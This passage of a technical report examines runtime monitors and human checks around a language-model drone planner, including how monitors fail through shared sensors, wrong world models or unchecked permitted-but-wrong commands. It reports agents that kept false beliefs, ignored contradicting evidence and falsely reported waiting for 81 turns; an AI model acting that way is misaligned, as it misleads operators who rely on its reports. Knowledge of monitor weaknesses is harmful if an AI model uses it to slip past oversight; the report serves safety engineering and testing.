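The percentages above come from runs in which the map ignored the clue. In the full design, if the model rates a clue as medium relevance or higher, the program raises the probability around it on the map, then checks the model's plan against the updated map. If the model mistakes a stranger's red mitten for the missing child's, the surrounding area will look more likely, and the plan to search there will be more likely to pass.

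Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues found that updating the map increased approvals for both near and remote clues, and they suggest that this could allow the drones more autonomy. But approvals would also increase if the clues were false. The team acknowledges that an envelope can share evidence with the model, causing confirmation bias. It proposes another monitor to assess the quality of the evidence and call for human oversight when it is low.

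The tests could not show how serious the problem is, because the map check was never tested on a plan that followed from a false clue. The model correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues, such as an old boot in the search for a three-year-old girl. Its mistakes were instead to miss three relevant clues out of 50, because a bird blocked the view in one scenario and it did not recognize the significance of campfire smoke in another.

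Leaving the map unchanged also causes errors. The remote clues were genuine, but the unchanged map rejected 44 percent of the plans that followed from them. A missing person's glove in an unexpected place should change the search. Checking each plan against both maps would be a sensible compromise. If a plan passes on both, evidence from outside the model supports it. If it passes only on the updated map, its approval depends on the model's reading of the clue, and a person should look at the photograph.

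The study also doesn't show how many wrong decisions the envelope caught, because it counted verdicts without establishing which plans were wrong. The rule worked well if the rejected remote plans were all unsound, but any that were sensible responses to real clues were false rejections. To find out, experts would have to label each plan as sound or unsound without seeing the verdict. The researchers could then report how many unsound plans the rule accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. The paper concludes that its approach can detect flawed or unsafe decisions, but the results show only that it flags search areas that are unlikely according to the map.

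The same rule could score trucks instead of search areas. Suppose the tracker gives a 90 percent probability that truck 14 came out of the depot and a 10 percent probability that truck 15 did. Truck 15 has a ratio of 0.11, so the monitor would probably reject it. But if a tree hides the gate, each truck might get 50 percent. Both then have a ratio of 1, *H* is at its maximum and the thresholds are at their loosest, so the rule could accept whichever truck the planner chose. Loosening the thresholds as uncertainty grows makes sense in a search, because a drone with little idea where to look should still look somewhere plausible. When a drone has to identify one target, the thresholds should become stricter as uncertainty grows, so that the monitor refers an even split to a person.

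### How reliable a person's confirmation is

The commander knows which truck the message meant, so asking the commander can supply the missing information, but only if the commander checks the planner's choice rather than deferring to it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people deferred a great deal to a robot in two simulated drone-warfare experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images in about five seconds, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random.

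When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. This happened even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and they had committed to their own answer before hearing its advice, which is a common recommendation for reducing overreliance. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. Participants were students or people recruited online, and they never learned whether their answers were right.

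Military training may make people less likely to switch to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 percent.

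Cadets also changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Training in the use of AI may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent during practice against the public's 52. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, and cadets are not yet officers.

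The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Kahn and colleagues appear to divide by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, which makes their percentages smaller. The tasks also differed. In the easier aircraft trials, participants could see the evidence and compare it with a guide. In the drone experiments, the evidence had disappeared, so participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. An operator asked to confirm a drone's target who sees only "Follow truck 15?" is in much the same position as the participants in the drone experiments.

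People may be more skeptical of a machine's moral advice than of its factual advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is only weak evidence against overreliance, because people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. The finding also may not apply to identifying a truck, which is a factual question on which a machine can seem more authoritative.

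A more accurate planner could make its operator less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of overreliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But people can also reject correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

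Time pressure makes careful checking harder. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) argues that a fighter pilot supervising armed drones while flying their own aircraft might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly labelled as a threat if a drone rapidly presented a list of targets. This is an argument about a future system rather than a measurement. GURU cites some field evidence on workload from a study in which one person supervised 100 robots, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

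Confirmations add up quickly. Suppose each drone needs a retasking decision every ten minutes and the operator takes 20 seconds to check it properly. One drone takes up about 3 percent of the operator's time, 20 take up two-thirds, and 30 take up all of it. Well before that point, new requests would arrive while the operator was still checking earlier ones, and the operator would be tempted to approve them unread.

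### Asking a question that adds information

The evidence suggests asking the commander to choose the target instead of approving the planner's choice. The gate could show pictures of both trucks, with their paths drawn on the map, and ask which one to follow. It would hide the planner's choice until the commander had answered, and the commander's answer would be final. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people gave their own answer first but could change it after hearing the robot's. Making the first answer final prevents the planner's choice from leading the commander to abandon a correct answer. As with other confirmations, the question has to reach the commander through a channel the planner can't access.

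This works only if the screen includes the right option. If the planner supplied the list of candidates, it could leave out truck 14, so the list should come from the tracker, with "neither" and "show me the video" as further options.

The drone also needs something to do while it waits. Suppose the commander takes 30 seconds to answer. The trucks are driving away from the junction at right angles to each other, so by then each is 120 metres from it and they are about 170 metres apart. A drone hovering above the junction could probably keep both in view. After the commander answered, it could catch up with the chosen truck in about 11 seconds, because it flies 11 metres per second faster than the trucks. Until then, the mission monitor could allow only actions that keep both possible missions achievable.

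With faster trucks, the drone might not be able to wait. Trucks moving at 15 metres per second would match its cruising speed, so it could never catch up if it fell behind. It would have to immediately follow one truck and ask the question on the way. The commander could still correct a mistake within half a minute, but by then the drone might have lost the right truck.

### How much authority the planner should have

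A designer still has to decide which commands the planner may issue without waiting for a person. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an "untrustworthy commander" whose commands go ahead if they pass the gate's checks.

GURU gives the language model much less authority. The model may translate what people want into structured records and help them review evidence, but it makes "no consequential decision". Other learned models can propose actions, and a rules engine can veto them. A validated reference, such as a physics solver, then has final authority, while people set the goals, approve consequential actions and can override the system. All seven authors work for MSBAI, which owns and sells the GURU software, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that a language model with checks around it is not enough.

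Their argument is strong for physical questions. A solver can test, for example, whether a reactor will overheat or whether two satellites will pass too close to each other. When no one can tell during operation whether a model's answer is right, a validated calculation is better evidence than agreement among several models. A model's average accuracy also matters little if a single violation could be disastrous.

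But no solver can calculate which truck a commander meant. In the two-truck case, translating the order is the consequential decision. If a language model wrongly translates "the truck that left the depot" as "truck 15", validated software will plan a safe pursuit of truck 15. GURU's division of labor catches this mistake only if the person who approves the action also checks the translation, so the quality of human confirmation matters as much as it does in a system built around an untrusted commander.

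The paper's results do not settle the dispute, because they do not show whether a language model should be allowed to choose a drone's target. In its closest comparison, several models predicted which close approaches between satellites would require an emergency report. The company's specialized model and a small language model trained for the same task effectively tied, scoring 0.628 and 0.622 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The specialized model did have an advantage, since its results varied less between training runs.

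GURU's work on teams of aircraft is closer to retasking, but it has no validated vehicle model to confirm the motion that a tactic produces. Rules check whether the tactic has enough active aircraft and radio links, and the controller treats separation between aircraft as a preference. In one simulated comparison, further training raised the success rate from 56 to 70 percent and the share of runs with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. The paper acknowledges that this part of the system does not yet meet the paper's own standard.

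The two approaches differ on how to handle a command that breaks no rule but that nobody has confirmed. Ramos Silva and Burke's approach lets it go ahead, so the drone can handle orders that nobody anticipated, but this does not catch the two-truck error. They recommend that a person separately confirm destructive commands, but following a truck is not destructive. GURU's approach holds a consequential command until it is approved, which is safer, but the requests can overload the operator and the drone can lose the truck while it waits.

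Designers can choose between these defaults according to how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the planner picks the wrong truck 5 percent of the time, and each mistake wastes ten minutes of flight. Mistakes then waste an average of 30 seconds per order, so a 20-second question is worth asking if the commander always answers correctly. If the commander catches only half the mistakes, the question saves an average of 15 seconds, which is less time than it takes. For a small change, such as pointing the camera at the other side of the road, the planner can act alone because the commander can reverse the change within seconds.

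These sums count a mistake as lost time, which is reasonable only if nobody will use the images to choose what to attack. Otherwise, a mistake could kill the people in the wrong truck. US policy requires human oversight of the use of force, but that oversight comes too late if the person deciding on the attack believes the drone followed the right truck. The drone should therefore wait for a person's answer before it switches to a new target, even if the truck gets away in the meantime.

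## Working out how much planner error is contained over a long mission

One wrong retasking decision can pass every check, and a long mission gives the planner many chances to make one. By the induction argument behind the verified switch, the surveillance drone is as safe on its four-hundredth command as on its first, as long as the argument's assumptions hold. The mission has no such protection. If *q* is the probability that a decision contains an error that passes every check, the probability of at least one such error in *n* decisions is

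1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

which approaches certainty as the mission gets longer.

### Forty decisions

Suppose the planner makes 40 decisions over a day of flights and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Without checks, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 percent. Suppose the checks stop 70 percent of the wrong commands. If the planner always replaces a refused command with a right one, the chance rises to 79 percent. If it recovers from only four refusals in five, close to the 22 out of 27 that Ramos Silva and Burke observed, the chance is 70 percent.

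In general, let *p* be the planner's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the checks stop, and *r* the share of refusals from which the planner recovers. The chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is then

(1 − *p*(1 − *cr*))ⁿ

| Case | Uncorrected errors per 100 decisions | Chance of none in 40 decisions | Decisions until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2 | 45% | 34 |
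| Checks stop 70%, planner always recovers | 0.6 | 79% | 115 |
| Checks stop 70%, planner recovers from 80% of refusals | 0.88 | 70% | 78 |

The last column shows how many decisions the planner can make with an even chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula, which is ln(0.5) divided by the natural logarithm of the success rate per decision. Ord proposed a similar constant-rate model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which predicts that an agent with an even chance of finishing a task of a given length has an 80 percent chance only on tasks about a third as long. For the planner without checks, the 80 percent length is 11 decisions.

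In the last row of the table, about two-thirds of the failures are errors that passed the checks, so they may go unnoticed. In the other third, the planner is stuck after a refusal, which an operator can see. For better checks and recovery alone to raise the chance of success from 70 to 95 percent, they would have to correct 94 percent of all errors. Fixed checks can't do that if more than 6 percent of the errors are valid but wrong commands.

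Lowering a planner's error rate may improve mission success less than expected. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1 percent, but only by making fewer malformed and out-of-bounds commands, which the checks would have stopped anyway. Errors still pass the checks in 0.6 percent of decisions, so with perfect recovery the chance of success is still 79 percent. The share of errors stopped falls from 70 to 40 percent, although the checks are as good as before. The rate of errors that pass is therefore a more useful measure than the share stopped.

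### When one mistaken belief causes many errors

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong decision does not make the next more likely to be wrong. At the opposite extreme, the planner misreads the first order in one mission out of fifty, records sector B as the place to watch, and gets all 40 decisions wrong. It makes no mistakes in the other 49 missions. Its error rate is still 2 percent, but the chance of an error-free mission is now 98 percent instead of 45. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that when errors tend to occur together, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates the chance that they all succeed.

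However, the planner is wrong throughout the one failed mission, whereas with independent errors a failed mission contains one or two wrong decisions on average. Repeated checks also help less, because a fixed check gives the same result on the same mistake. If "watch sector B" passes once, it will probably pass every time. Suppose five decisions depend on the same misreading, and the checks detect 70 percent of such misreadings. The chance that all five commands pass is then 30 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if each check were an independent chance to catch the error.

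Real agents often fail in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of software agents back to the first error behind the failure. That error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 74 of the runs, the agents kept the resulting false information and used it again. In 68, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing, and nobody has yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

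*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, a difference that an average error rate does not show.

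Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, so that the task needed no planning. They then altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

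This is encouraging for planners that reason before they act, but the test would not detect a persistent false belief. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. By this measure, a planner could plan for the wrong sector throughout and still score perfectly if each step was correct for that sector.

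### What a refusal gains and costs

A refusal can expose a mistaken belief long before the mission fails. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the first error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Suppose the drone's planner misreads the map and places sector A 3.5 km north of the launch point instead of 2 km. The command gate refuses the first flight there because the planned destination is beyond the 3 km fence. If the planner then rereads the map correctly, that refusal prevents every later error the misreading would have caused.

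The planner could also correct the command without correcting the belief. If it is told only that the target must be within 3 km, it might send the drone 2.9 km north, where the drone would watch the wrong area for twenty minutes. Wang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the false information. Typically the agent changed its next action, kept the belief and got stuck again in a different way. A refusal should therefore include the measured facts that contradict the command, in this case the map's coordinates for sector A.

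After a second refusal, engineers could also clear the planner's notes and give it the original order and the drone's current state. Restoring an agent to its state before the first error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake. If the planner misreads the order a second time, only the commander can correct it.

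Refusals also use up time and battery. At 3.1 seconds per turn, about 50 refused attempts would use up the surveillance drone's 154 spare seconds, even if it only hovered while the planner tried again. If the planner kept sending the drone back towards the fence once a minute, the spare time would run out on the third attempt. Waiting can use up just as much. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If the drone's planner did the same at 3.1 seconds per turn, the drone would hover for more than four minutes.

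False rejections can cancel the benefit of the checks altogether. If the checks refuse a share *f* of acceptable commands, and the planner recovers from these refusals as often as from justified ones, the failure rate per decision becomes

*p*(1 − *cr*) + (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *r*)

With the earlier figures and 2 percent false rejections, the chance of a successful mission falls from 70 to 60 percent. With 8 percent, which is within the range that Tsai and Hariri measured for their mission monitor, it falls to 37 percent, lower than with no checks. The checks break even at just under 6 percent false rejections. This calculation counts every failed recovery as a failed mission, which is too pessimistic if an operator can step in. The checks may still be worth having for safety, but a builder who adds them to protect the mission should measure false rejections first.

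The gate could limit the effects of a loop by returning the drone to its last approved task and alerting the operator after three refusals for the same reason.

### The risk of physical harm

The proof that the switch keeps the drone safe assumes a monitor that works. A real monitor has some chance of failing, so some physical risk remains, and it accumulates with flight time. Suppose the planner issues one unsafe command per 10 flight hours and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000. The rate at which unsafe commands get through is

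0.1 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 100,000 flight hours.

Now suppose the monitor and the backup controller get the drone's position from the same navigation unit, which gives a wrong position without warning once in 10,000 hours. The monitor then approves a command that will take the drone over the fence, and the backup controller would brake too late even if it took over. This adds a breach risk of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the risk from the planner's commands. A planner that never issued an unsafe command would reduce the total risk by only 9 percent. The calculation is pessimistic because it counts every navigation fault as a breach, though a drone hovering far from the fence might not cross it.

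A second source of position would help if the drone landed whenever the two disagreed. It would have to land using instruments that still worked, such as gyroscopes and a height sensor. The same jamming could make two satellite receivers fail, so the sources should work in different ways. If one fault in twenty still affected both, the rate of shared faults would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the planner's commands would again be the larger risk.

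Multiplying the planner's error rate by the monitor's miss rate is safe only if the miss rate applies to the commands the planner gets wrong. Strong wind among buildings, for example, could both confuse the planner and make the monitor's predictions less accurate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two pieces of software, because they cannot assume that the two fail independently.

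Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way round this for a complex component paired with a very simple one. The simple one may be perfect, meaning that it never fails at its task. Engineers can get a cautious upper limit on the pair's failure rate by multiplying the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is not perfect. If they are 99 percent confident that the drone's monitor is perfect, the limit is 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁵ this way would take 99.99 percent confidence, which is hard to justify for any but the smallest program. The true risk could be much lower than the limit, but engineers would need other evidence to show it.

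### When the monitor has a wrong picture of the world

Flawless monitoring software still makes wrong decisions if it has wrong information about the surroundings. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in cars and reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated driving system had failed to detect or had ignored something in the car's path. A monitor that took its list of obstacles from the same system would have approved the command to drive on.

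Their monitor makes its own list of obstacles, using a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by changes in slope. The algorithm does not determine what each obstacle is, because the car must avoid boxes as well as pedestrians. It is simple enough that the researchers could prove how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. The monitor brakes the car if it finds an obstacle that the neural network missed and that the car could hit before stopping.

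The guaranteed detection distance limits speed, just as the distance to the fence does. The simulated car was limited to 17.71 metres per second, which corresponds to detecting the back of a stationary car from about 21 metres away. The surveillance drone brakes less sharply and has a longer delay, so with the figures used for the fence, the same detection distance would limit it to about 10 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A scanner that reached 100 metres in clear air would reach only 10 in haze, and the drone would have to fly below 7 metres per second. The drone also needs a way to detect haze, or the monitor will use a range that the scanner no longer has.

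Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. When they deleted the vehicle from the neural network's output and kept the car below the speed limit, the results matched those of a car that braked immediately. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than one that braked immediately.

They also tested the detection algorithm on recordings from real roads in clear weather, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers examined each one and concluded that the algorithm had detected the obstacle every time. In 153 cases, the label in the data was larger than the obstacle, and in the other 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into parts.

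This result can't support a miss rate of one in 10,000, as assumed for the drone's monitor. Even if the obstacles were independent, an algorithm that missed one in 2,500 would have about a 5 percent chance of missing none in the sample. They were not independent, because the same vehicle could appear in many frames. The geometric proof is better evidence, but only under its assumptions, which include an unobstructed laser beam and, for the guarantee against collisions, stationary obstacles.

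Independent sensing can also cause unnecessary stops. *Synergistic Simplex* compares three designs in simulation, with ten runs of each design per test. In the first test, the neural network missed an obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor but never crashed with one. In the second test, the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no direct danger, and no car crashed. Perception Simplex stopped for the obstacle so often that the car finished its route in only one run. The paper's new design finished seven runs because its monitor also used the neural network's estimate of where the lanes were.

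In a separate test, the monitor sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so the planner could change course before the monitor had to brake. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. Like explaining a refusal, sending the location helps only if the planner responds in time.

The monitor may use output from an earlier component, including the network, only if a fault in that component could not corrupt the obstacle detection the monitor is checking. Otherwise, the same fault could cause both the detection and the monitor to fail. For instance, a monitor that used Claude Fable 5's inaccurate map of the office would also have treated the wall as a doorway.

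*Synergistic Simplex* treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. This seems too optimistic, since in the tests one neural network produced both from the same camera and laser data, and a bad image could corrupt both at once. The paper's guarantee assumes that the sensors work and does not cover lane and obstacle detection failing together. In that case, the paper's formulas give Synergistic Simplex a higher risk than Perception Simplex, which ignores the lanes. Designers who use this method should test for joint failures instead of relying on a diagram of how the components connect.

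### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator needs separate figures for the mission and the vehicle, because a single success rate can hide a serious weakness in either.

| Quantity | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Wrong commands that pass every check, per decision | People compare accepted commands with the commander's orders |
| Number of separate causes behind those errors | Trace each error back to the belief or message that produced it |
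| Share of refusals that lead to a correct command, and the time each takes | Flight records, not the planner's own report |
| False rejections per mission | Fly missions in which every command is acceptable |
| Unsafe commands per flight hour, and the share that the monitor misses | Flight records for the first; deliberate faults like the planner's own for the second |
| Rate of faults that affect both the monitor and the backup controller | List every sensor, power supply, computer and map that they share |
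| Time spent outside the conditions that the proof assumes | Compare weather, obstacles and sensor health with those conditions |

The mission figures should come from missions of the intended length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments with two open models on a task in which a program could score every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to consult. A planner that does well on ten decisions with a short list of rules may therefore do worse on the first ten of forty decisions with a long list.

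Success rates at different mission lengths also cannot show whether errors become more or less likely during a mission. In 2026, Ord dropped the constant-rate model and concluded that agents' error rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the drone's missions have clear orders and a 1 percent error rate per decision, and the other half have vague orders and a 10 percent rate. The average rate on the first decision is 5.5 percent. Most of the missions with vague orders soon go wrong, so the average rate among missions still free of errors after 20 decisions is 2.2 percent, even though the rate within each mission stays the same.

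Flying each mission more than once helps separate these explanations. Suppose half of all flights succeed. If every mission has a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, two attempts at a mission will both succeed 25 percent of the time. If the planner always succeeds with some orders and always fails with others, both attempts will succeed 50 percent of the time. The evaluator can then look for what the failed orders have in common, such as a place name that appears twice on the map.

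## Testing the envelope and getting it approved

A good planner issues few unsafe commands, so ordinary flights provide little evidence of how well its monitor works. Testers can get that evidence by deliberately making the planner, or a program standing in for it, issue unsafe commands.

### Flying at the boundary on purpose

The US Air Force did this in July 2023 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, operators launched a small uncrewed aircraft, the Osprey MK III, and switched control to its onboard autonomy software, which testers had programmed to leave the permitted airspace. Each time the aircraft was about to cross the boundary, a watchdog program disengaged the autonomy and sent the aircraft to a safe point. The team flew five times over three days, for a total of 2.7 hours.

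The watchdog is part of TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. TACE sits between the autonomy and the autopilot, where it checks commands and passes back the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. Kucinski's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* describes TACE's first flight test, in which it turned a hand-launched drone towards a safe area if the drone approached a virtual border. An operator can follow and manage a test from a ground station, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*.

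From this position, TACE can also alter what the autonomy receives, which lets testers create situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. Testers of the surveillance drone could tell the planner that the drone is 500 metres south of its true position. The planner would then order flights that end too far north, and the monitor, which still has the true position, should stop the drone before it reaches the fence. An operational drone should fly without this feature, because a fault in it would mislead the planner.

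The Eglin flights show that the watchdog could take over from software that ignored the boundary. DVIDS does not mention any test in which the watchdog had a wrong position or ran late, or in which the autonomy software made a mistake inside the permitted airspace.

The flights were also short. If a system runs for *t* hours without a failure, and its failure rate is constant, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*t* per hour. For 2.7 hours, the limit is about one failure per hour. Showing a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight.

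Deliberate misbehavior makes this more manageable, because testers can count attempts instead of hours. The surveillance drone's monitor would have to stop about 30,000 unsafe commands in a row to support the earlier assumption that it misses at most one in 10,000. Ten computers could simulate that many in about two days if each attempt took a minute. The attempts would have to vary as much as the planner's real mistakes do, and the simulation would have to match the aircraft. Jäger and colleagues' robot strayed much farther on a real floor than in simulation, which is a reason to check the simulated braking distances in flight.

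### A language model behind a commercial monitor

*Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) describes experiments at SAIF Autonomy. Harris co-founded the company, which made the runtime-assurance module used in the tests. In one experiment, a language model directed a small drone's search, and the module kept the drone within its restrictions throughout. In three others, the module enforced zones that closed at set times, steered the drone around a non-cooperating aircraft, and made many small corrections to keep it inside a narrow air corridor.

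The company has an interest in good results, and Harris's slides do not give the number of flights or how often the language model sent a command that would have broken a restriction. If it never sent one, the search did not test the module. Ramos Silva and Burke's geofence trials had the same problem whenever a model refused the order. A script that always sends the forbidden command would avoid this problem. Harris also lists verification of the module's components as future work, so the monitor in these experiments was promising but not yet verified.

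The company's stated aim was to find out what such a system should require, and the resulting list is useful. Engineers should prove that each recovery action brings the drone to a safe state after the type of violation it handles. The module should respond within a fixed time, avoid switching back and forth, and log each intervention with its cause. The language model should be able to handle a denied command and keep track of the mission's progress. Harris also wants limits on the model's language understanding to prevent dangerous misinterpretations, but this is much harder to test because nobody can list every way to misread an order.

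### Six tests for the surveillance drone

An evaluator could begin with a virtual fence well inside the real one, so that a failed test does no harm.

| What to test | How to provoke it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary cases | Order a full-speed flight straight at the fence, with a tailwind | The drone stops inside the fence with the planned margin left |
| Stale data | Freeze the position reading during that flight | The backup controller takes over within a fraction of a second |
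| Sensor faults | Shift the reported position by 10 centimetres every second | The monitor detects a conflict with a second sensor before the error reaches 3 metres |
| False rejections | Fly acceptable routes close to the fence and zone R | The drone completes its watch with few or no interventions |
| Repeated refusals | Send the same forbidden waypoint twenty times | After the third refusal, the drone returns to its last approved task and the gate alerts the operator |
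| Permitted but wrong orders | Have the planner choose truck 15 when the operator asked for truck 14 | The automatic checks pass, and the operator catches the mistake |

In the boundary tests, how far from the fence the drone stops is more informative than whether it crossed. The 45-metre switching distance included 3 metres for position error. If the drone's position estimate is accurate and it still stops only 1 metre from the fence, it has passed the test but used up 2 of those 3 metres, so some other part of the calculation must be wrong. Testers should also vary when the bad command arrives, to catch the kind of timing fault that Slagel and colleagues' proof revealed.

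At 15 metres per second, position data that is only 0.2 seconds old is already 3 metres out, which uses up the whole allowance. When Ramos Silva and Burke's server has stale data, it refuses commands that start the drone moving or add energy, but still accepts commands that recover it. This works well if the drone is hovering, but refusing new commands doesn't slow a drone that is already flying towards the fence, so testers should freeze the data in flight as well as on the ground.

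A slow sensor fault is harder to detect than a sudden one. A check for jumps would catch a sudden 50-metre change in the reported position. An error that grows by 10 centimetres per second looks like ordinary noise from one reading to the next, but it reaches 3 metres after half a minute.

Testers should also break two rules at once. Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed a defect in their own server in which a height check could have hidden a geofence breach. Tests that broke only one rule at a time could easily have missed it.

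The last row of the table tests the operator, since the automatic checks should accept both trucks. Testers could plant wrong choices among many correct ones while the operator is as busy as on a real mission. If operators caught all of 60 planted mistakes, the testers could be 95 percent confident that operators miss no more than about 5 percent of such mistakes. Operators who expect a test may check more carefully than usual, so the miss rate on real missions could be higher. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

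### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

Approval depends on how engineers designed and built the system as well as on test results. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269-21, describes an accepted way to design runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is an international standards organization. Its standard uses the term "complex function" for the unproven component, here the language-model planner, and surrounds it with four parts:

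- The **input manager** checks incoming data before the other parts use it. For example, it can compare a reported change in position with a separate measurement of speed.
- The **safety monitor** decides whether the planner or the aircraft is behaving acceptably.
- The **switch** passes on either the planner's output or the backup's, as the monitor directs.
- The **recovery function**, or backup controller, keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

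The standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. For the surveillance drone flying at full speed, the limit is the fence and the threshold is the line 45 metres inside it. Crossing the fence counts as a failure of the runtime-assurance system, whatever the planner did to cause it.

It also defines coverage as the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's battery monitor works everywhere, but the drone's only recovery function is to land immediately. Over a lake, the monitor would detect a low battery, but the recovery function would put the drone in the water. The lake is therefore outside the system's coverage, and the engineers must either add another recovery function or keep the drone away from the lake.

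F3269-21 leaves the level of rigor for each monitor to a safety assessment of the whole aircraft and its intended operation, which examines what would happen if each part failed. The same fence monitor could need much stronger evidence for flights over a crowd, where a drone that leaves its area could kill someone, than for flights over empty fields, where it may damage only itself.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the monitor, switch and backup need a higher level of assurance than the component they control. Engineers lose this separation if they define the unproven component so broadly that it includes the monitor. They must then either hold the monitor to the planner's lower level, which defeats its purpose, or raise the planner to the monitor's level, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model.

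Ramos Silva and Burke say their command gate differs from this standard in two ways. No formal safety assessment set the gate's level of assurance, and the gate mostly rejects commands instead of handing control to a recovery function. Suppose the planner commands the drone to fly north at 15 metres per second, and the gate accepts the command because the drone is still far from the fence. A minute later the planner commands a higher speed. The gate rejects this, but the earlier command is still in force, so the drone keeps flying north. Rejecting a command is safe only if the drone can safely continue what it was already doing. A recovery function would brake the drone whether or not a new command had arrived.

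F3269-21 also allows the monitor to return control to the planner once the planner's behavior becomes acceptable, so designers have to state and test their condition for doing so.

The standard is meant partly to let engineers upgrade the complex function after the first approval with few changes to that approval. If they replace the language model, the evidence about the fence still applies, but testers should repeat the tests for wrong orders with each new version because it may misread different messages.

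### Assurance levels and "certified" autopilots

Civil aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, and each higher level requires more evidence, such as tests that exercise the code more thoroughly.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
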